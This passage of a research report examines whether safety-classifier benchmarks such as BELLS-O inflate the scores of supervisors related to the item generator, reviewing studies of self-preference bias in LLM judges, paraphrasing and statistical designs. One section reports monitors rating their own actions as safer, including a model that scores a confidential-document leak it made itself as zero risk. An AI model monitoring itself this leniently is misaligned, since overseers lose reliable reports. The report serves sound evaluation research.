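with a further term for the quality being rated, such as completeness. The family bias is the bonus that a judge gives to its relatives' answers over equally good answers by strangers.

The GPT and Claude judges gave their relatives such a bonus, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The self-bias of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was small, around 0.02 on a scale where most ratings fell between 0.90 and 1, but it was enough to change which of the two ranked higher. The lack of a bonus from the Mistral judges is relevant to BELLS-O, even though Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested older Mistral models on quality rather than harm.

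Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, designed their experiment specifically to measure family preference. Judges from four families compared answers by the same four families, and no judge saw its own text. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in all. The table shows how often each family's answers won, counting a tie as half a win:

| Author's family | With the related judge | Average with the three unrelated judges | Difference in points |
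|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (before rounding) |

Comparing judges on the same text removes the effect of the text's quality. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers to everyone else's, but so did the unrelated judges, so that preference could reflect quality rather than favouritism. The Yi judge favoured its relative by 7.6 points compared with the other judges, even though it gave that relative slightly less than half of its votes.

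The average difference was 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. On the subset where two human annotators agreed on the better answer, adding their choice to the analysis barely changed the family effect. The true preference could be larger, because Awuni and colleagues counted a case as a tie if the judge changed its choice when the order of the answers changed. This happened in 55.4% of cases, and counting them as ties hides any preference in them.

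Newer models show the same tendency. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and rank all eight answers to each. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. This gap was 0.32 places for one Qwen model and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the average bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the questions used for that test.

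On average, the two judges from an answer's own family ranked it 1.27 places higher than the six outsiders did. This average includes the model that wrote the answer, so Ansari and colleagues do not treat it as a separate measure of family preference. But combining the two averages gives an estimate of the bonus from the author, s, and the bonus from its sibling, f, both relative to the six outsiders. The family average gives (s + f)/2 = 1.27. The sibling is also one of the seven other judges in the first figure, so s − f/7 = 1.22. Solving these gives s ≈ 1.4 and f ≈ 1.2, so models favoured a sibling's answers almost as much as their own.

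Doctors have not finished checking these answers, and two models from one company may simply agree on what makes a good medical answer. Still, both this result and Awuni and colleagues' suggest that judges favour their own model family, even after allowing for quality.

### Does familiarity explain the preference?

Awuni and colleagues also measured how well each judge predicted the answers, using the first 400 characters of each. The average log probability per token was −0.69 for a relative's text and −1.38 for a stranger's, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. Since every family's text counts towards both averages, differences in entropy between authors should largely cancel out. The gap of 0.69 nats therefore estimates how much better a relative predicts a text than a stranger does, and it is more than twice the 0.3 nats in the earlier invented example. However, these texts were full answers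 rather than one-line requests.

Controlling for this difference in predictability shrank the family effect by 61%, but the effect remained significant. Familiarity could therefore explain a large part of the preference. Awuni and colleagues do not call it the cause, since some other factor might make text both easier to predict and better. Testing whether familiarity is the cause would require an experiment that changes how predictable an answer is without changing how good it is.

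In another study, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that familiarity explains less of the bias. They had twelve models judge whether texts met specific criteria. A program could check many of these, such as whether a text avoided commas or whether code passed a certain test. They measured how often each judge passed outputs that had in fact failed, then divided its rate for its own outputs by its rate for unrelated models' outputs.

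If familiarity were the whole explanation, this ratio should fall to 1 when a judge's own outputs and other models' outputs are equally predictable. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, it was still 1.48 for code and 1.03 for medical conversations. In a separate test, the judges had to identify which outputs were theirs. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs they correctly identified and 0.72 for those they did not.

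That seems to show that recognition drives the bias, contrary to what Li and colleagues found with students' text. But St. Amand and colleagues showed that models tend to claim good text as their own, by their own standard of good, so a judge's high rating of an output might lead it to claim the output, rather than recognition leading to the high rating.

### From preferring an answer to judging harm

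Giving a yes-or-no verdict is closer to a supervisor's job than choosing the better of two answers, and Pombal and colleagues found a family effect in such verdicts too. On code, eleven of the twelve judges were more likely to pass a failed output if a related model had written it. The ratio was between 1.15 and 1.70 for eight of them, but 8.95 and 11.91 for the two OpenAI judges.

The OpenAI figures need some caution, because GPT-5 rarely makes such mistakes, so its ratio compares small numbers, and because the failures of strong models are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared outputs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio for its own code fell from about 20 to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and to zero in the easiest. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most of the family ratios were indistinguishable from 1. On medical conversations, the Llama and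 Claude judges were stricter with related models than with unrelated ones.

Where there was a bias in these tests, it mostly made the judge overlook faults. Self-preference was also stronger for criteria that describe something undesirable, the kind of thing a supervisor looks for. A supervisor with the same bias would miss more of a relative's harmful text, so its detection rate on synthetic items would fall. In the toy model, lowering the harm score of a related author's messages by 0.4 would reduce detection of the harmful ones from 90% to 81%.

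*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of leniency in monitors that check their own actions. Ten models rated the correctness or risk of code and of actions such as forwarding an email. The same action appeared either in a user's message at the start of a new conversation or in the model's own earlier turn, and nothing else changed.

Models rated their actions as safer and more correct when the actions appeared in their own turn. GPT-5 separated its working code from its faulty code almost perfectly in a new conversation, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the code was in its previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same turn. In one test, a monitor became five times as likely to approve insecure code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation,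 but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself.

The position of the text alone did not produce the full effect. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's code as though it had written that code itself. Across the coding tests, models were lenient mainly towards text they had actually written. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own output, but do not show how.

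This leniency largely disappears in a new conversation, which is where an ordinary supervisor reads each message. The supervisor also didn't write its relative's text. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that supervisors are lenient towards related models, though it is stronger evidence against assuming that a model will become more suspicious of text it recognises as familiar.

Ministral 3B's high detection rates and its false alarms on the BELLS-O output test do not look like leniency. If a fingerprint caused them, its effect must have been the opposite of the preference most of these studies report, perhaps because the model had learned to associate the generator's style with harm. None of the experiments with judges tested for such an association, because the judges assessed whether a text was good or correct, not whether somebody meant harm by it.

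## Does paraphrasing remove the traces?

If a supervisor reacts to a generator's style, having another model reword the text could remove that influence. When Waibl and colleagues did this with all their synthetic items, Ministral 3B's detection rate on requests fell from about 97% to about 94%. Paraphrasing rarely removes every trace of the original generator, since a classifier trained on the paraphrases can often still identify it. But a zero-shot supervisor gets no such training, so the remaining traces may no longer affect its verdicts.

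### How BELLS-O reworded its items

Waibl and colleagues chose rewriters that were not among the supervisors they tested, because a supervisor might otherwise have been tested on text in its own style. They rewrote the requests with Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, a 2023 model descended from Meta's first LLaMA.

An ordinary paraphraser replaces the generator's style with its own. To avoid this, the team trained Wizard-Vicuna to turn machine wording back into human wording. They collected about 7,000 human-written prompts and had the BELLS-O generator paraphrase each one in three ways: more simply, more formally and with a different structure. They then trained Wizard-Vicuna with the paraphrases as input and the human originals as targets.

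The team used LoRA, which trains only a small add-on called an adapter. For each weight matrix it adapts, the adapter is the product of two much thinner matrices. At the rank of 16 used here, adapting a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix means training 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

Before training, the team kept only pairs in which the embeddings of the paraphrase and its original had a cosine similarity between 0.65 and 0.95, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. Pairs above 0.95 are nearly copies and would have taught the model to return its input unchanged. Pairs below 0.65 differed in meaning and would have taught it to change the meaning of its input. The team used this filter to build the training pairs, so it does not guarantee that the finished test prompts kept their meaning.

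The training pairs also differ from the test prompts because the generator reworded other people's ideas for the pairs but invented the prompts itself. The adapter was therefore not trained on whatever traces the generator leaves when it writes freely.

For the output test, the team had no human-written harmful answers to use as targets, so they instructed Dolphin 2.2 70B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, to rewrite each answer at the sentence level and preserve its intent. Nothing in this procedure pushes the text towards human wording. The same developer fine-tuned both Dolphin 2.2 and the generator. If it trained them on similar data, Dolphin may share some of the style it was supposed to remove.

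Waibl and colleagues checked the result by running four commercial detectors of AI text on five human-written samples, five unparaphrased ones and five paraphrased ones. The unparaphrased samples scored 95% to 100%. On three detectors, the paraphrased and human samples both scored between 0% and 20%, and on the fourth both fell in a similar range between 30% and 70%. General detectors evidently no longer classify the paraphrases as machine-written, but the finding is limited because the samples were few and none of the detectors had been trained to recognize this generator.

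### What survives a rewrite

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite the texts from their author-identification experiment in three ways. It paraphrased them, translated them into Chinese or summarised them in one paragraph. They then trained a new classifier on each set of rewritten texts:

| Text | Five chat models (chance 20%) | Four small assistants (chance 25%) | Four base models (chance 25%) |
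|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

Translating the text into Chinese removes almost all of the original English words, but the classifier still identified the right chat model more than 90% of the time. Much of what identifies a model must therefore be in the content of its text, such as which points it includes and how much detail it gives. Summarizing removes most of that, and accuracy fell accordingly. Sun and colleagues' earlier test with shuffled words suggested that most of the signal is in word choice, which is compatible with this result because word choice also reflects content.

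These texts were mostly full answers, so the figures are more worrying for the BELLS-O output test than for its short requests.

Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, found that traces of a dataset can also survive rewriting. They trained a classifier to distinguish C4 from FineWeb, two large collections of web pages that differ mainly in how their makers filtered them. Its accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 50% for chance. They then had GPT-4o mini rewrite both collections under three different instructions and trained a new classifier for each. Accuracy was 83.2% when the instruction was to rewrite sentence by sentence and keep the format, 79.5% when it allowed more freedom, and 66.0% when it also discouraged unnecessary formatting.

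Humans wrote most of these pages, so the experiment provides little evidence about model fingerprints specifically. It does suggest that rewriting sentence by sentence, as Dolphin 2.2 did, leaves most of a text's traces in place. Rewriting also can't change which pages a dataset contains.

### Why a surviving trace may stop mattering

Classifiers do much worse on paraphrased text if they weren't trained on any. McGovern and colleagues tested an n-gram classifier that separates human from machine text. Paraphrasing with a model called DIPPER lowered the classifier's F1 score from 0.992 to 0.761.

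In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) studied the harder task of naming the author. The candidates were people and six language models, and the texts included news stories, scientific abstracts and restaurant reviews. A classifier trained only on the original texts had an average F1 score of 0.77 on new originals. The score fell to 0.33 after ChatGPT paraphrased the texts once. A second and third paraphrase made little further difference (0.31 and 0.29).

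Sun's classifiers lost about 4 to 16 points after a paraphrase, depending on the group of models, while Tripto's lost more than half its score. The studies used different models and texts, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a difference in training probably explains most of the contrast. Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on the paraphrased text to see whether any evidence of the author remained. Tripto and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on the original text could still recognize the author after paraphrasing.

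A zero-shot supervisor is closer to Tripto's classifier, because whatever makes it react to a related model's text was fixed before the test and can't adjust to a paraphrase. Paraphrasing can therefore stop a fingerprint from raising the supervisor's score even if the fingerprint is still recoverable. The BELLS-O paraphrasing could have helped in this way despite Sun's 91.4%, although this doesn't show that it did.

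Untrained judges can be sensitive to very small changes in wording. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had models choose between their own answer to a reading question and a competitor's. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the competitor's was right. An outside model then replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. Mistral Small 24B, which was fine-tuned to make the BELLS-O generator, picked the correct answer in 26.8% of these cases before the replacement and 33.5% after it.

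Mahbub and Feng also checked whether the synonyms had simply made the answers worse. The five main judges reacted much less to the same changes in answers that other models had written. Human annotators who compared 500 pairs of original and altered answers saw no difference in quality.

A more thorough rewrite had the opposite effect. When the judge paraphrased its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in its own style, it preferred its own wrong answer more often than before. Mahbub and Feng argue that, without a difference in style to go on, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. A clumsy paraphrase of the competitor's answer could also have contributed. If Mahbub and Feng are right, paraphrasing does not remove the effect of shared beliefs on judges, and it should not remove the effect of shared ideas of harm on supervisors.

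### The rewriter's own fingerprint

When Tripto's classifier misidentified the author of a text that ChatGPT had paraphrased, it mostly named ChatGPT. When the researchers counted ChatGPT as the correct answer for these texts, the average score was only 6.9% below its original level. Google's PaLM 2 also left its own style on its paraphrases. The classifier's mistakes were spread more evenly on texts paraphrased by DIPPER, a dedicated paraphrasing model that was not among the candidate authors.

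A rewriter can even be trained to imitate a particular model. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026), classifiers attributed 47% to 70% of the rewritten texts to whichever model the researchers had chosen to imitate.

A human reader may not notice some of what a rewriter adds. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase text whose meaning was fixed. They discarded unfaithful paraphrases and trained a student model on the rest. The student's preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points. As in other subliminal learning experiments, the student picked up the trait only through training, which a zero-shot supervisor does not get.

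Paraphrasing test data may shift an advantage from models related to the generator to models related to the rewriter. Both BELLS-O rewriters descend from Llama models, and so do some of the supervisors. Waibl and colleagues argue that this should not matter, because the rewriters come from the first two generations of Llama and those supervisors from the third and fourth. The difference in generation probably helps, since classifiers can often separate two generations of Llama more easily than two sizes of the same generation.

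The released scores for requests show no clear advantage for Llama-based supervisors either. Llama Guard 4 and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard have synthetic gaps of +4.9 and +4.0 points, somewhat above the median of +2.8. But they did 7.0 and 1.2 points worse on the synthetic prompts than on the prompts from existing datasets alone, while the median supervisor did about 2 points worse.

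OpenAI's models may also be related to the request rewriter, because the Vicuna models were trained on conversations with ChatGPT. The gaps for OpenAI's models range from −15.0 to +9.9, so they show no consistent advantage. The adapter's human targets should also have suppressed much of Wizard-Vicuna's style. Dolphin 2.2 had no such targets, and the output test has no human-written answers for comparison, so the same check isn't possible there.

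### Changes in meaning and difficulty

Paraphrasing can also change a supervisor's score by making the item easier or harder to judge. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) uses the term "semantic fragility" for cases where a guard model labels a response safe and a faithful paraphrase of it unsafe, or the reverse. Such a change may have nothing to do with who wrote the text.

Several features of the BELLS-O request rewriter could affect how difficult its paraphrases are for a supervisor. The program cut its output at the end of the first sentence, so a request that stated its purpose in one sentence and asked a question in the next had to fit into one. It also strongly discouraged repeated tokens, which may explain some of the odd wording. In one published example about self-harm, the original contains the word "overdose", while the paraphrase expresses the same intention without it. The paraphrase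 would be harder for a supervisor that relies on such words, whichever model wrote the original.

In the output test, paraphrasing probably made the harm more obvious. Waibl and colleagues report that the rewriter sometimes changed an answer's meaning slightly and removed the generator's hedges. This left the harmful answers as harmful as before or more so. Paraphrasing could also have removed a fingerprint that raised detection, in which case the two effects might cancel out.

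### What a fall in score can prove

If one supervisor's score falls after paraphrasing, this shows only that the change in wording affected the score. A fingerprint is more plausible if unrelated supervisors' scores stay the same, but the new wording may still contain something that this one model handles badly. If the score doesn't change, the supervisor may still have had an advantage, because the paraphrase may have left the relevant traces in place.

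BELLS-O lacks a control in which the human-written requests are paraphrased too. Those requests never carried the generator's fingerprint, so any fall in their detection rate must come from the paraphrasing itself. Suppose paraphrasing lowers a related supervisor's detection rate by 9 points on the generated requests and 5 points on the human-written ones, and lowers unrelated supervisors' rates by 2 points and 1 point. The extra fall on generated requests is then 4 points for the related supervisor and 1 point for the unrelated ones. The difference, 3 of the original 9 points, is what can be attributed to the fingerprint.

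*LLM Self-Recognition* tests whether a hidden mark in a model's text survives paraphrasing by DIPPER. If only the marked text is paraphrased, it differs from the human text in both the mark and the paraphrasing, so the paper includes a control in which both texts are paraphrased. The method found the mark less accurately in the control, which means that paraphrasing only the marked text had made the method look more robust than it was.

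A general rewriter that alters human and machine text to a similar degree would be a fairer control than the BELLS-O adapter. The adapter learned to make machine text sound human, so it might hardly change requests written by people, and the resulting small fall on those requests would be misleading.

Waibl and colleagues could also run the experiment in reverse, since they have already used the generator to paraphrase thousands of human prompts. They could have it paraphrase the 300 harmful requests that the team wrote by hand, so that the requests had the generator's wording but not its choice of subjects. If that wording is what helped Ministral 3B, its detection rate on the paraphrased requests would rise by more than the rates of unrelated supervisors.

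## How can a benchmark maker test for this inflation and prevent it?

One generator wrote all the synthetic requests in BELLS-O, so nobody can separate the effect of its model family from the effect of the particular items it wrote. A benchmark maker can separate them by using several generators, each related to some of the supervisors but not to others. If family matters, supervisors should score higher on items from related generators than their general ability and the difficulty of those items would predict.

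### Crossing generators with supervisors

Suppose a team picks uncensored generators from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It tests supervisors from all four families, plus a few with no known relation to any of them. Every generator gets the same instructions and list of subjects, and writes as many benign items as harmful ones. People label each item without knowing which model wrote it, and every supervisor judges every item.

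The team can then describe each detection rate as a sum:

detection rate = average + supervisor effect + generator effect + family excess × R.

The supervisor effect is how much better or worse than average a supervisor does across all items. The generator effect is how much easier or harder than average a generator's items are for all supervisors. R is 1 if the supervisor and generator are related and 0 otherwise.

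Here is the smallest version, with invented detection rates:

| Supervisor | Items by a Mistral generator | Items by a Qwen generator | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral family | 95% | 87% | +8 |
| Qwen family | 90% | 88% | +2 |

The family excess averages 3 points, which cannot be calculated from either supervisor's gap alone. The two gaps differ by 6 points, and this difference counts the excess twice because each supervisor is related to one of the generators. The other 5 points of the Mistral supervisor's 8-point gap come from the Mistral items being easier for everyone. That is also why the Qwen supervisor does better on Mistral items despite its own family excess.

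If the second column contained human-written items instead, none of them would come from a model related to either supervisor, and the difference between the gaps would equal the family excess. In BELLS-O, Ministral 3B has a synthetic gap of 4.9 points and GPT-5.2 has one of 2.6, so this comparison gives an excess of 2.3 points.

The team needs at least three families to estimate each family's excess separately, since with only two it has to assume that both have the same excess. It could also replace R with a degree of relatedness, because judges favour models trained on their own outputs much more than they favour other models in their family.

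The same calculation works for false-positive rates on the benign items. As in the toy model, comparing the two excesses helps distinguish a learned association with harm from familiarity with the text. The benchmark needs many benign items too. Waibl and colleagues note that a supervisor with no false alarms on 300 benign prompts could still have an actual false-positive rate of up to 1.3%.

Strong supervisors have little room to improve, so statisticians usually work with the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of percentage points. On that scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is about as large as one from 98% to 99%.

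*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends generalised linear mixed models, a family of methods that can do this and also estimate how difficult each item is. The researchers tested them on 22 language models and three benchmarks, according to *New Report*, a summary by NIST, the US standards institute that published the work. The methods often gave more precise estimates than simple averages but required more assumptions about the data.

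### How many items does it take?

The number of items limits what BELLS-O can show about any family excess. The standard error of a synthetic gap, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if the team drew new items of the same kind, is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

where p₁ and n₁ are the detection rate and number of synthetic items, and p₂ and n₂ are those of the other items. For Ministral 3B this is √(0.961 × 0.039/380 + 0.912 × 0.088/720), or 1.45 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the gap of 4.9 points is uncertain by about 2.8 points either way.

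A family excess is the difference between two such gaps. If both gaps have a standard error of 1.45 points and the two supervisors' results are independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.45 × √2 = 2.05 points. An effect must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% significance level. A test using the BELLS-O items could therefore reliably detect an excess of about 5.7 points between two supervisors, but not one of 3 points.

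Detecting a 3-point effect would require a standard error of 3/2.8 = 1.07 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so the team would need (2.05/1.07)², or about 3.7, times as many items, which is roughly 1,400 synthetic and 2,600 other harmful items.

Comparing two supervisors takes fewer items if both judge the same ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) explains that questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, so subtracting one score from the other cancels part of the luck in choosing questions. If the two supervisors' results on individual items have a correlation of r, the required number of items falls by the fraction r.

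The reduction in items needed may be modest. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six open-weight models on 1,497 multiple-choice questions. A first analysis accounted for each question's subject but not for the question itself, and gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models. Adding a term for each question lowered the standard error to 1.30 points, so about a third fewer questions would give the original precision. With the same reduction, a safety benchmark would still need about 2.5 times as many items as BELLS-O.

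Similar items have the opposite effect. If a generator writes ten variations on phishing, a supervisor that misses one will probably miss others, so the ten provide less information than ten unrelated requests. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

Adding families can help more than adding items. A supervisor may happen to suit a generator for reasons unrelated to family, and extra items from that generator will not average this out. With one generator and one supervisor from each of G families, the standard error of the average excess is σ/√(G − 1), where σ is the typical size of the differences that the sum leaves unexplained, including chance. If σ is 2 points, two families give a standard error of 2 points and five families give 1 point, which is just enough to detect an excess of 3 points.

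A σ of 2 points is plausible. Among the eight unrelated BELLS-O supervisors that were about as strong as the Mistral ones, the synthetic gaps had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, although all eight judged items from one generator.

The team should also decide in advance which excess it will test. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared every pair at the 5% level. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair seemed to differ. Waibl and colleagues became suspicious of Ministral 3B after it won, and with 24 supervisors in the benchmark, many other patterns might have looked suspicious.

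Human review of the items is the main expense. Running the supervisors is cheap. On the BELLS-O output test, GPT-5.2 cost $0.95 per 1,000 prompts and Ministral 3B cost about $0.01.

### Checking the items directly

A team can measure the fingerprint by training a classifier to distinguish its generators from one another and from human writers, before and after any paraphrasing. Training data are easy to get because the generators can write more items from the same instructions. Low accuracy suggests that the fingerprint is weak but doesn't prove it.

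High classifier accuracy shows that a fingerprint exists, but not that any supervisor responds to it. To test for a response, the team could rank one generator's harmful items by how confidently the classifier recognises their author. If the fingerprint raises detection, related supervisors should detect the most recognisable items better than the least recognisable ones, and this gap should be wider than it is for unrelated supervisors. The comparison with unrelated supervisors is essential because recognisable items may also be more typical examples of harm, which could make them easier for any supervisor to detect.

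A benchmark maker can also use the classifier to give more weight to synthetic items that do not look synthetic. Wang did this in the chart-reading benchmark, where a classifier distinguished charts with inserted signals from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.93. Wang weighted each altered chart by 1 − e, where e is the estimated probability, based on the chart's background features, that it was altered. The models still failed to read the signals, so obvious traces of editing in the background probably did not explain their failure.

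In a safety test, a synthetic item to which the classifier assigns a 90% probability of being synthetic would get a weight of 0.1, and a human-written item with the same probability would get 0.9. This method, called overlap weighting, concentrates the comparison on items that could plausibly have come from either source.

Uneven weights make the result less precise because a few items dominate it. The effective number of items is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each item's weight. In Wang's study, it fell from 351 pairs of charts to 208. The same proportional loss would leave BELLS-O with about 225 effective synthetic items and widen the uncertainty on Ministral 3B's gap from 2.8 to 3.3 points, even if the human-written items were not weighted.

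A very accurate classifier makes the loss much worse. If 340 of the 380 synthetic items get a weight of 0.02 and the other 40 get 0.5, the effective number is only 71. Wang also warns that weighting cannot remove traces that the classifier's features do not capture. A related supervisor might respond to those traces.

A supervisor's own report of whether it noticed a fingerprint would be nearly worthless. Judges favoured their own students' answers even though they couldn't recognise them, and Sonnet 4.5's explanations of an earlier choice changed with the wording of the question.

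### Reducing the advantage

The most direct safeguard is to report scores on human-written items separately and use them for the ranking. BELLS-O reports these scores, but with 300 hand-written harmful requests, Ministral 3B's detection rate is uncertain by about 3.4 points, compared with 1.6 for the full set. Hand-written items also reflect their writers' interests and are hard to obtain for some kinds of harm and for testing output filters.

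A generator unrelated to every supervisor would in principle solve the problem, but few uncensored models come from outside the supervisors' families. Even if a team finds one, somebody may release a supervisor based on it a month later. An obscure or outdated generator is less likely to end up related to a supervisor, but it may write worse items.

Mixing generators is easier, and it works well on ordinary benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues combined questions from several models while keeping the test the same size. Average self-bias was 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. The reduction comes mostly from each model writing a smaller share of the test. A model with a self-bias of about 0.1 on its own questions should have a self-bias of about 0.033 when it writes only a third of the test.

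Mixing the questions also reduced self-bias more than correcting them one at a time. In mathematics, having the models paraphrase each other's questions lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.107. Combining paraphrasing with shared topic lists and checks against other models' answers lowered it to 0.100. Mixing the corrected questions then lowered it to 0.022. The full method, which also gives less weight to the more biased generators, used about 30% more tokens.

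Suppose a supervisor in a safety test has a family excess of 3 points, and its relative writes a fifth of the synthetic items. Its advantage on the synthetic items falls to 0.6 points, and to about 0.2 points on the whole test if a third of the harmful items are synthetic. Supervisors from other families gain a similar small amount from their own relatives, so the ranking among them hardly changes. A supervisor with no relative among the generators is still at a slight disadvantage.

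The mix has to be balanced within each label. Otherwise the author again predicts the label, as in the second HateBench study.

### Who is related to whom?

All these methods depend on knowing which models are related, and undisclosed training data can hide a relationship. If a supervisor was trained on the generator's outputs without the team knowing, the team will put it in the unrelated group. Its advantage will then raise that group's average and make the family excess look smaller than it is.

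Several tools can trace a model's ancestry, but most need access to its internals. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) average a model's internal vectors over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and use the direction from one average to the other as the model's fingerprint. They matched all 76 derived models they tested, including fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions, to the correct one of six base families.

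This method seems well suited to safety tests because it still works to some extent on models modified to stop refusing. Their similarity to the originals fell to about 0.5, while unrelated models scored below 0.1. The method is less suitable for Ministral 3B because it compares vectors of equal length, and Mistral shortened the vectors when it made that model. A pruned Llama model, with many of its parameters removed, also had a similarity of only about 0.3 to other descendants of the same base.

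Wu and colleagues' TokenPrint method compares the words that models rank as most likely to come next, and it works across models of different sizes. For each of five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it ranked 33 candidates for the base model that developers had started from. The correct base model came first in one case and second in the other four, behind a close relative. The method can therefore identify a model's family more reliably than its exact base model.

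TokenPrint gives high scores to models that share only training data. This is a drawback for someone investigating whether a company copied a model, but it matters less to a benchmark maker, who cares about similar writing rather than ancestry. A benchmark maker could use the overlap score to measure how closely models are related in the crossed design. The score still worked fairly well with only each model's five most likely next tokens, but some commercial supervisors return only a verdict and don't reveal these tokens.

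Tracing a model from its outputs alone is harder after heavy fine-tuning. In a test on image generators, *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) attributed 551 of 576 sets of images from lightly modified or merged models to the right base model, but only one of 360 sets from models heavily fine-tuned for a particular style. Text may behave differently, but if it doesn't, the official ancestry of a heavily fine-tuned generator would overstate the risk of inflated scores.

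### Disclosure and current guidance

Since tracing is unreliable, a benchmark maker should name every model that wrote, filtered, rewrote or labelled the items, give its exact version and instructions, and record which models handled each item. BELLS-O does much of this. Readers can connect Claude Haiku's large synthetic gap with its role as the filter only because Waibl and colleagues disclosed that role and published detection rates by source. The main omission is that they did not publish rates by source for the unparaphrased items.

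If a benchmark team discloses its generator and instructions, a developer can produce similar items and train on them. The team can reduce this risk by keeping some generators and their items private until it replaces them.

Official guidance covers parts of this. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from a network of AI institutes representing nine countries and the European Union, recommends using diverse test items so that shared quirks affect the results less, calculating whether a test has enough items, and checking automated scoring against human judgements. But it is meant for evaluators who use existing tests, mostly tests of what models can do, and doesn't cover how to build a test or how to test safeguards. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a request for comments on NIST's own draft guidance, describes consistent practices in this field as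 "only beginning to emerge".

Safety benchmarks have so far used parts of the crossed design. Pramod and colleagues had one generator write both harmful and benign items, and the two HateBench studies used several generators. BELLS-O could come close to the full design by giving the same instructions to an uncensored model from outside the Mistral family and having both generators also write benign requests. The existing supervisors could judge the new items for a few dollars.
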